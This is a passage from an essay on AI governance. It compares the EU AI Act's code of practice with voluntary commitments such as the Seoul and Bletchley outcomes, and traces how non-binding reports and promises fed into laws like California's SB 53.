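The EU's code is an exception to the pattern, because a very large group helped to produce one of the most demanding texts. This was possible because participants could give their views but couldn't block the text. The independent chairs could keep a rule that Meta disliked, and the Act would still apply to Meta if it refused to sign the code. Elected politicians had already settled the main duties in the Act, which the European Parliament passed by 523 votes to 46. Developers also had a strong reason to comply, since they otherwise risked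 losing a market of about 450 million people.

Commitments become weak when each participant can block them or leave without a penalty, not when many people are consulted. Small groups can also produce weak commitments, as six companies and one government did with the White House Accord. The dialogue between the United States and China has only two members and has so far constrained neither country.

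Some of the trade-off remains even in the EU case. The Commission wanted the leading companies to sign, so those companies could influence the drafts in ways that an authors' group or a charity couldn't. Also, only citizens of the 27 EU countries had votes. A user in Kenya may benefit if a company applies its European safety procedures everywhere, but had no part in choosing them.

### The case for bodies that bind nobody

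Supporters of non-binding bodies think they should be judged on more than whether a company changed course. Lawmakers need definitions, risk categories and an account of the facts that people in different countries accept, and these are easier to agree on when nobody will be fined as a result. For example, the EU took most of its legal definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries whose AI principles aren't binding.

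The *International AI Safety Report* is a stronger example. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and Bengio led the experts who wrote it. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that California's SB 53 draws on the report for the four kinds of risk in its incident-reporting rules, and that the report's three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The participants spoke anonymously, and legislators might have reached similar categories without the report. Still, any shared vocabulary between American and Chinese law would be notable, because the two governments agree on so little.

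The Seoul commitments support this defence even better. Companies first promised voluntarily to write safety frameworks, which gave lawmakers a model to copy. Within about a year and a half, both SB 53 and the EU's code included the same requirement. By then, most leading developers had a framework and couldn't plausibly claim that writing one was impossible.

Voluntary bodies can delay regulation. Companies can use them to argue that laws are unnecessary, and a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to a summit instead. This delay is a problem because AI capabilities advanced a long way between Bletchley and the first enforceable rules. The UN panel's dilemma about evidence applies here too, since shared facts are of little use if governments agree on them only after the harm.

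The laws that followed have also mostly copied the easier promises. The promise that would constrain frontier developers most is the one made at Seoul, not to build a model whose risks were intolerable. SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which developers must stop. The EU's code comes closest to making the Seoul promise enforceable, but it largely lets each developer propose what level of risk is acceptable.
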